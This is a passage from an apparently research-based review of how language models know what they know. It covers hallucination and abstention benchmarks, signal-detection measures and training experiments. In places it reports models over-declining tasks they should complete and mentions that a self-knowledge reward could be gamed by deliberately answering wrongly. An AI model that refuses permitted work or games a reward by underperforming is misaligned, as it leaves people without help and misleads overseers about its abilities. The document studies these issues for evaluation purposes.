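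The answer breakdowns for Fable 5.1 and Carbon are estimates from rounded published figures, adjusted so that the first three rows add up to 100%. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Carbon's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
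| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Share of its answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |

Both models are far ahead of those from a year earlier, but most of Fable 5.1's progress comes from greater factual knowledge. Its share of correct answers was 29 percentage points higher than GPT-5's in November 2025, and its share of wrong answers was 27 points lower. The hallucination rate fell much less, from 81% for GPT-5 to 69% for Fable 5.1, which still usually gives an answer when it doesn't know the right one.

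The hallucination rate is a poor measure of whether self-knowledge grows with factual knowledge, because learning more facts can raise the rate. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10% of questions it had declined, and nothing else changed. It would then answer 78% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. It would make no more errors than before, and its net score would rise to 56. But because it no longer declined any questions, every question it did not get right would have a wrong answer, and its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%.

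This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, in which accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. In this example, learning more facts would lower the two parts' combined contribution to the model's index score from 8.4 points to 7.8.

A rising hallucination rate in a newer model is therefore ambiguous. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder attributed the rise to Opus 5 answering more often when it was uncertain.

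Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more detailed figures for the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, using the earlier version of the benchmark for both. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. This means wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change.

The figures fit two explanations. Fable 5.1 may have learned more facts and also become more willing to guess, or it may have known the same facts and lowered its threshold for answering, so that it answered some questions it had about an even chance of getting right. Some of the answers may also have come from a different version of Claude, because Anthropic's system passes requests it flags as unsafe to another version.

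### What a declined question hides

Carbon has the better net score and makes far fewer errors, but this does not show that it is better than Fable 5.1 at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. To measure that, we would need to know how many of the declined questions Carbon would have answered correctly.

The table shows four possibilities for 100 questions. Carbon gets 59 right and 5 wrong, and declines 36. For simplicity, the table counts partly right answers as refusals. AUROC is calculated from the decision to answer or decline alone, as if the model had only two levels of confidence.

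| Declined questions it would have got right | Accuracy if it answered everything | Errors avoided | Right answers withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 36 of 41 | 0 of 59 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 68% | 27 of 32 | 9 of 68 | 0.86 |
| 18 | 77% | 18 of 23 | 18 of 77 | 0.77 |
| 33 | 92% | 3 of 8 | 33 of 92 | 0.51 |

The same published scores are compatible with excellent discrimination and with almost none. The last row is unlikely, since Carbon would need to have far more knowledge than any other model without showing it. But the benchmark gives us no way to choose among the first three rows. In the second, Carbon would have as much knowledge as Fable 5.1 and would be withholding about one right answer in eight.

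We can infer even less about Fable 5.1's discrimination from its results, because it declines so few questions. If all 10 questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong, the same calculation would give an AUROC of only 0.66. That figure is low because Fable 5.1 answered most of the questions it would have got wrong, but it may still have been less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

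To match Carbon's results by raising its threshold for answering, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold 17 of its 22 wrong answers and only 9 of its 68 right ones. It would need to be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the benchmark does not test whether it is.

### Moving the threshold on SimpleQA

A model's threshold for answering can alone change these scores greatly, as SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models show. Applying AA-Omniscience's formulas to the figures Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 gives GPT-5-thinking-mini a net score of −4 and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with −51 and 99% for o4-mini.

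In 2026, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure. Its net score fell from −5 to −55 and its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 98%, even though the instruction didn't change anything the model had learned. The 50-point drop is as large as the gap between the best AA-Omniscience scores of November 2025 and November 2026, although the two benchmarks use different questions.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that corrects errors in the answer key and removes near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. The 13 models tested on it differed greatly in their threshold for answering. The table shows seven of them, with wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

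| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 88% |

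Only the two Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5 declined more than half the questions, and none of the four got more than 20% right. We would expect a model that knows less to decline more often at the same threshold, but knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the same share right, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

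Two pairs of models allow a fairer comparison because the models in each pair come from the same developer and answered similar shares of the questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 36% and got 46% of those answers wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 34% and got 63% wrong. GPT-5 Mini answered 40% and got 57% wrong, while GPT-5 Nano answered 42% and got 76% wrong. In both pairs, the model that knew more was wrong less often when it answered. This is not clear evidence that it was better at recognizing which questions it could answer correctly, because the same pattern would appear if both models declined at random.

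The main score on SimpleQA Verified is F1, the harmonic mean (a type of average that stays close to the lower number) of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. It can be written as:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{coverage}}$$

A guess therefore raises a model's expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 55.6%, so it gains by answering any question it has more than a 28% chance of getting right. GPT-5 Mini has an F1 of 24.6%, so its threshold is about 12%. F1 gives some credit for declining but still rewards guesses that will usually be wrong, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues identify in scoring by accuracy alone.

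The grader also ignores some expressions of doubt. If a model names one answer but adds that it isn't sure, the grader marks the answer right or wrong, so even a useful warning doesn't change the score. If the model names two answers without choosing between them, the grader counts the reply as declining.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test of facts recalled from memory. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of all questions right, slightly more than GPT-5. Among the questions each model attempted, however, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. From these figures and GPT-5's F1 score, we can estimate that o3 answered about 98% of the questions and GPT-5 about 87%. Across all questions, GPT-5's rate of right answers was only about 1 percentage point lower than o3's, but its rate of wrong answers was about 10 points lower.

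If GPT-5 and o3 had the same factual knowledge, GPT-5 must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. But GPT-5 may have more factual knowledge than o3 and have declined some questions it would have got right, in which case its refusals were less accurate than they seem.

### Questions that nobody can answer

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA contain only questions that have known answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one example, a dog's owner reports a prescription of 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions contain false assumptions, depend on personal opinion or concern matters that nobody has settled.

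The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting all the information before the final question. They measured recall, the share of these unanswerable questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 88% of the time on a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that average recall barely changed with size. Results varied much more by type of question. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never declined to answer on a set of medical cases with missing details.

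Declining to give a dog's dose when the question omits the dog's weight is weak evidence about self-knowledge in the sense used here. No model of any size could work out the dose, and recognising this takes careful reading of the question. A model could do that perfectly without knowing which facts it had memorised, or it could know the limits of its memory very well and still overlook the missing weight.

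Questions about recent events come closer to testing self-knowledge, because the model has to recognise that its training data may be out of date. On one such dataset, models that answered more questions correctly were less likely to decline when the answer had changed since their training. This could mean that more knowledge makes it harder for a model to recognise its limits, or that the more accurate models were willing to answer at lower confidence.

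Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain. To isolate this effect, they compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science problems, which reasoning training targets.

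Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. When one problem was missing information, the model made up the information and then solved it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention in Tülu 3, an open family of models, through the stages of post-training. Training on example answers and on human preferences improved abstention for most types of question, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. The researchers suggest that rewarding definite right answers teaches a model to give definite answers even when it should abstain.

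At least part of the drop seems to come from the models' threshold for declining to answer. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite final answer. A prompt describing when a model should decline also raised recall, without causing many more unnecessary refusals. The models could therefore detect some of these situations without further training. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can make up for a lack of reasoning about uncertainty.

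Reasoning may even make a model better at ranking its answers by confidence while making it less willing to say "I don't know". In Cacioli's atlas of stated confidence, the version of Qwen3 Next that reasoned at length had a higher AUROC, a measure of this ranking ability, than the version that didn't.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination and the threshold separately. It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, file storage and booking systems. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions that differed in one detail. The agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one task, several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

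Liu and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the agent made the right decision on both versions. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

Because every task has a known right decision, the researchers could apply signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. Let *H* be the share of tasks an agent declined when it should have declined, and *F* the share it declined when it should have acted. Discrimination is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), and the threshold is *c*:

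$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that declines equally often on both kinds of task has a *d′* of zero. A positive *c* means the agent tends to act rather than decline.

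Suppose one agent declines 84% of the tasks it should decline and 16% of those it should complete, which gives it a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. A second agent declines 50% of the tasks it should decline and 2% of those it should complete, which gives it a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of about 1. The two agents are equally good at telling which tasks to decline, but the second needs stronger evidence before it declines.

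Liu and colleagues found *d′* values ranging from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published *d′* and *c*.

| Model | *d′* | *c* | Declined when it should | Declined when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
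| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 48% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same discrimination, but Opus declines much more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't. A test that counted only correct refusals would have ranked Opus well ahead. The two DeepSeek models also discriminate about equally well, but the newer one declines less often because its threshold for acting is lower.

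Other families improved in discrimination, though not always steadily. In the GPT-5 series, *d′* went from 1.39 for the original model to 1.21, 1.20 and 1.37 for the next three tested, then rose to 1.78 for GPT-5.5. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the early changes could be noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. In their results, agents that completed one version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to correctly decline the other version. But a strong tendency to act would produce the same pattern, since it would make an agent more likely to complete the first version and less likely to decline the second.

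The *d′* results suggest a closer link with general ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the highest values, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the commercial models, had the lowest.

Changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold for declining. When Liu and colleagues added strict instructions to check for problems before acting, Opus 4.7 declined 41% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 19%, while its *d′* hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77). In Gemini 3 Flash, the same instructions also raised *d′*, from 1.49 to 1.90. The instructions listed the kinds of problem in the test, which may have helped the model look for them.

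These tasks test whether an agent notices and acts on warning signs, such as conflicting records or a missing tool, rather than whether it knows the limits of its memory. In tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it.

The same calculation works for factual questions if a model answers them twice, once when allowed to decline and once when told to guess. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' two runs in 2026 give a *d′* of roughly 1.2 and a *c* close to zero. Artificial Analysis could produce such estimates for dozens of models with very different amounts of knowledge by adding a second run to AA-Omniscience in which the models had to guess.

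## Experiments that change the training: human feedback, accuracy training and training to abstain

Testing one model before and after a single training step can give better evidence of cause and effect than surveys and benchmarks do. If the step raises only accuracy or only discrimination, the two are less closely tied than the surveys suggest.

### Human feedback and temperature

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of the MMLU exam, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after post-training. The post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

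RLHF can upset calibration because it has a different objective from pretraining. Suppose option B is right on 70% of the questions that look alike to the model. In pretraining, the model does best by giving B a probability of 70%. If it earns a reward for each right answer instead, it does best by always choosing B, which pushes the probability towards 100%. The model's confidence then rises by up to 30 percentage points without any increase in its knowledge.

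Much of this damage may be easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, and that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. This is the correction that Guo and colleagues used, which divides the model's raw scores *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

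For a judgement with two options, such as "true" and "false", confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. At a temperature of 2.5, the same gaps give 83% and 69%. Raising the temperature moves every confidence towards 50%, which can repair calibration. A judgement with a larger gap still has a higher confidence, so the ranking of a fixed set of judgements and its AUROC stay the same.

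With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. For example, if a four-option question has one option 2 points behind the leader and two options 10 points behind, the confidence in the leader is 88%. If another question has all three options 3.2 points behind, the confidence is 89%. At a temperature of 2.5, these confidences become 67% and 55%, so the order reverses. Changes this large should be uncommon, but temperature is guaranteed to preserve AUROC only for two-way judgements.

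OpenAI reported only calibration for GPT-4, so the model's discrimination may not have changed.

### More confident errors after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training. Each model answered about 22,000 short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. The study used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence in it. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

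The table gives the change for each model. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts. As it did for AI agents in the previous section, *d′* measures how far apart a model's confidence is on right and wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers with 95%+ confidence | Wrong answers with 95%+ confidence | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52% → 42% | 20% → 45% | 0.9% → 10.5% | 1.5 → 1.1 |
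| Qwen3 8B | 46% → 38% | 18% → 61% | 0.4% → 12.8% | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 46% | 11% → 49% | 0.4% → 4.9% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58% → 48% | 13% → 45% | 0.6% → 4.8% | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51% → 43% | 25% → 70% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 1.6 → 1.5 |

Confidence also rose for right answers. Measured by *d′*, discrimination fell clearly in two models and changed little in the other three. These values are rough because calculating them assumes bell-shaped distributions, and the base models made only 38 to 104 confident errors each. Still, most of the increase in confident errors seems to come from a general rise in confidence, which fits Cacioli's finding that Llama 3 8B discriminated about equally well before and after post-training.

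The shift affects anyone who uses a fixed confidence cut-off. If a user accepted only answers with at least 95% confidence, 3% to 4% of the accepted answers from the base models would be wrong, compared with 10% to 26% from the post-trained models. The user would have to find a new cut-off after each round of training.

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, so these models lost calibration without gaining factual knowledge. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, which included solved examples for the base models and used a chat format for the post-trained models.

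Huang and colleagues tested how much the format mattered by giving three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The researchers conclude that the changed weights account for most of the effect, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral 7B, two thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. The size of the increase is also uncertain, since for Qwen3 8B it was 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in this one.

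They also examined direct preference optimisation (DPO) more closely. DPO uses pairs of responses and widens the gap in probability between the preferred response and the rejected one. The standard formula rewards a wider gap, however wide it already is. As they trained Mistral 7B repeatedly on the same preference data, its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth, and its calibration error rose from 28 to 41 points. Confident errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after the eighth pass.

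When Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the gap, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and confident errors fell slightly, to 1,480. Calibration error still rose to 36 points. The ceiling prevented the most extreme errors, but the model's average confidence kept growing while its accuracy did not change.

### Splitting risk into better answers and better refusals

Other training steps do raise accuracy. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they also improve discrimination by separating two ways that training can lower the error rate of a model that may decline questions. The model can turn wrong answers into right ones, which the paper calls answering ability, or decline the questions it would have got wrong, which the paper calls distinguishing ability.

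Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it answers 60 and declines 40. Of the 40 it declines, it would originally have got 30 wrong. Among the 60 it answers, it has corrected 5 old errors and made 2 new ones. That leaves 40 − 30 − 5 + 2 = 7 errors, a risk of 12%. In general, at coverage *c*,

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

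where *r*₀ is the original error rate, *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Here they are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.75.

For comparison, if an outside filter on the unchanged model also withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, 10 of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, a risk of 17%. Both systems decline equally well, so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from its better answers, even though it makes the model look better at knowing when to decline.

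### Training for accuracy alone

Zhang and colleagues first trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They trained each model separately on three sets of factual questions. In all nine combinations, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points on questions the models had not seen in training. The models may therefore have become better at retrieving facts they already held, rather than learning many new ones.

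They then measured confidence in four ways. They averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, asked each model for P(True), and computed semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning. They also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was right.

In the two Qwen models, accuracy training mostly caused only modest changes in AUROC. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC often fell substantially for every measure except the probe. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe to the model after training, and the probe's AUROC stayed fairly stable. So the network probably still held information that separated right answers from wrong ones, but less of it showed in its token probabilities, its judgements of its own answers and the spread of its samples. The probe also had an advantage because it learned from answers already marked right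 or wrong.

Overall performance usually improved despite the losses in AUROC, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers leaves fewer for the filter to remove. Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's error rate over all levels of coverage, and this average fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure.

Llama's results on TriviaQA show where this stops working. The table compares the model's error rate before and after accuracy training at two levels of coverage.

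| Coverage | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% → 12.4% | 13.8% → 10.8% |
| 74% | 7.1% → 9.7% | 8.2% → 6.0% |

At 90% coverage, the filter withholds few answers, so the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in discrimination. At 74%, it withholds more answers, so discrimination matters more, and the more accurate model makes more errors when the filter uses semantic entropy. Whether the training helped therefore depends on how cautious the user wants the model to be and how the user measures its confidence.

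### Rewarding a model for declining

Developers can also include refusals in the reward. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues (2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues trained their three models with TruthRL and compared them, at the same coverage, with the original models plus an outside filter. The TruthRL models made fewer errors, with an average risk of 27% compared with 31% for a filter based on semantic entropy.

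Hardly any of that advantage came from better refusals. Of the questions the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84% wrong, compared with 85% for the questions declined by the semantic entropy filter. The rest came from better answers, since TruthRL's net corrections averaged about 5% of the questions it answered.

Using a weaker filter as the baseline would have led to a different conclusion. P(True) reached 75% and token probability only 59%. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, 44% of the answers that token probability rejected were wrong. The model got about 40% of all the TriviaQA questions wrong, so rejecting answers at random would have done almost as well. Compared with token probability alone, TruthRL would have appeared to produce a large gain in self-knowledge.

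Semantic entropy performed much better here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 (about chance) for post-trained ones. That figure may describe only confidently answered questions, because they repeatedly sampled only those. In 68% of the confident errors, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so no measure of disagreement between its answers could detect the error.

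TruthRL also gave poor control over how confident a model must be before it answers. If declining earns *a* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and different coverage. When Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with these rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairs of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama on questions about obscure subjects, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for declining increased. The models had learned to decline many questions they would get wrong, but had not learned to require more confidence before answering when declining earned more.

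Teaching a model to decline questions may not require knowing which of its answers are wrong. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained two versions of each of six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to reply "I'm not sure" to some questions. One version was trained to decline the training questions that the original model had got wrong, and the other to decline those on which the original model's token probability was low, whether or not its answer was right.

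The versions showed no detectable difference at roughly equal coverage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers fell from 45% to 15% with the marked answers and to 16% with token probability. The test had only 700 questions, so it could have missed a modest difference. But the result suggests that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to act on a signal it already has. The training did not help with errors that the original model made confidently.

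### Training aimed at self-knowledge, and what size limits

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains self-knowledge more directly. The model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for saying yes when its answer is right or no when it is wrong. If the second point were the only reward, the model could cheat by always saying no and deliberately answering wrongly.

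The method copies the model many times, makes small random changes to each copy's weights, scores the copies and moves the original towards the changes that scored best. Here *d′* compares how often the model says yes when its answer is right with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also tested three commercial models without this training.

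| Model | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 0.20 → 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 |

Before training, *d′* rose with size among the Qwen models. After training, the three models had nearly equal *d′*, and each had an AUROC of about 0.75 when the probability of "yes" was used as its confidence. The 1.5B model improved as much as any without becoming more accurate, so its low initial score did not reflect a lack of capacity. A researcher who compared only the original models would have mistaken a difference in how well they reported their knowledge for a difference in what they could report.

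The highest score a model can reach may still rise with its size. The trained models may have stopped at the same level because they shared a training method and a coarse yes-or-no reward. Higher scores are possible on similar questions, and Kadavath and colleagues' trained 52B model reached 0.87 on trivia. Asaria and colleagues found that, without abstention training, plain token probability had an AUROC of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86 for Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B, so small models can exceed 0.75. For Qwen3 models, the values were 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73, with the largest model lowest.

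The larger Qwen models also got more questions right, so their remaining errors may have been harder to recognise. This problem applies even more to the commercial models. A trained 3B model matched GPT-5.2 on *d′*, but GPT-5.2 correctly answered most of the questions that the small model only had to recognise as beyond its knowledge.

In another experiment, learning new facts did not improve a model's self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the answers in a set of questions about invented events. Accuracy on the set rose from 1% to 52%, but *d′* stayed low, moving from 0.23 to 0.20. The model then received the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia, which included no questions about whether it knew the invented facts. Its *d′* on the invented events rose to 0.65, while its accuracy barely changed, at 51%.

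Learning new facts alone did not enable this small model to report which facts it had learned, but training on other facts did. The starting value of 0.23 is unreliable because the model gave almost no right answers. The second comparison is more reliable because accuracy was nearly the same before and after. It is also evidence that the model learned more than which trivia topics are difficult.

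Self-knowledge training does not always carry over so well. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence as a number. For each training question, they sampled several answers and counted how often the most common one appeared. They then trained the model to state, as its confidence, how often answers with that much agreement were right.

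After training, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC on school maths problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 75 points to 4. Accuracy did not change noticeably on any of the three question sets, so the improvement in confidence scores was not due to better answers. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the raw level of agreement among its sampled answers instead of the matching success rate, AUROC was about the same but calibration error was 27 points higher. The improvement in discrimination therefore came from the sampled answers, and the marked answers were needed only for calibration.

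The gains shrank on new subjects such as law and medicine, where AUROC rose by 0.05 on average, and disappeared when the task changed. A model trained to state its confidence in one answer got no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not improve stated confidence. If both tasks relied on the same internal estimate, and training had improved that estimate, training on either task should have helped with the other. Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1 mini broader gains, but Llama did worse at the choice than when it was trained on the choice alone.

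Some apparent gains also come from a change in how researchers measure confidence. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The first figure uses confidence the models stated in words, and the second uses a trained reading of their internal activity, so training accounts for only part of the difference.

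### Reasoning training: better confidence or worse?

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training models to reason at length, but the evidence on how this training affects self-knowledge is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. That count is probably a little unreliable, because the published scores for two of the six models are identical in every column.

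The table shows three other pairs of models on short factual questions, where reasoning improves accuracy little. NonambigQA contains questions with a single clear answer. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first.

| Pair | Questions | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 13 → 4 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81% → 82% | 8 → 3 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
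| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | TriviaQA | 72% → 69% | 13 → 10 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill | NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 30 → 20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64% → 57% | 25 → 21 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | NonambigQA | 51% → 45% | 30 → 29 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly but discriminated better, as measured by AUROC. Although the gains are small except in GLM, they are hard to explain as a by-product of accuracy.

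The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which R1-Distill considered alternatives or changed course, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 4 to 16 points and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Ordinary models improved when the prompt included three examples of such reasoning, and GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 without further training. Considering and rejecting another candidate gives a model evidence about its answer that it would lack if it answered at once.

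*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports the opposite effect on discrimination. It also compares ordinary and reasoning models of the same size and design, but on long answers graded piece by piece. Reasoning raised precision (the share of pieces that were right) by 78% and cut calibration error by 61%, but it lowered AUROC by 23%. Reasoning had no detectable effect on calibration once the analysis controlled for the higher precision. Overconfident models look better calibrated when they make fewer mistakes, as the Humanity's Last Exam scores showed.

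The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. On short factual questions, reasoning hardly changes which answers are wrong, so a higher AUROC suggests that the model judges the same errors better. In the long answers, reasoning removed many errors, and the model had failed to catch the remaining ones in its own checks, so AUROC could fall even if the model's judgement did not get worse.

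Even on short questions, the benefit of reasoning depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones on these questions. Yoon and colleagues got no consistent gain from forcing models to reason for longer, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models more overconfident. In AbstentionBench, reasoning training made models less likely to decline to answer.

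Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, removed differences in training by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi tested the 8B and 32B versions on five sets of maths, science and exam questions, with eight answers to each question.

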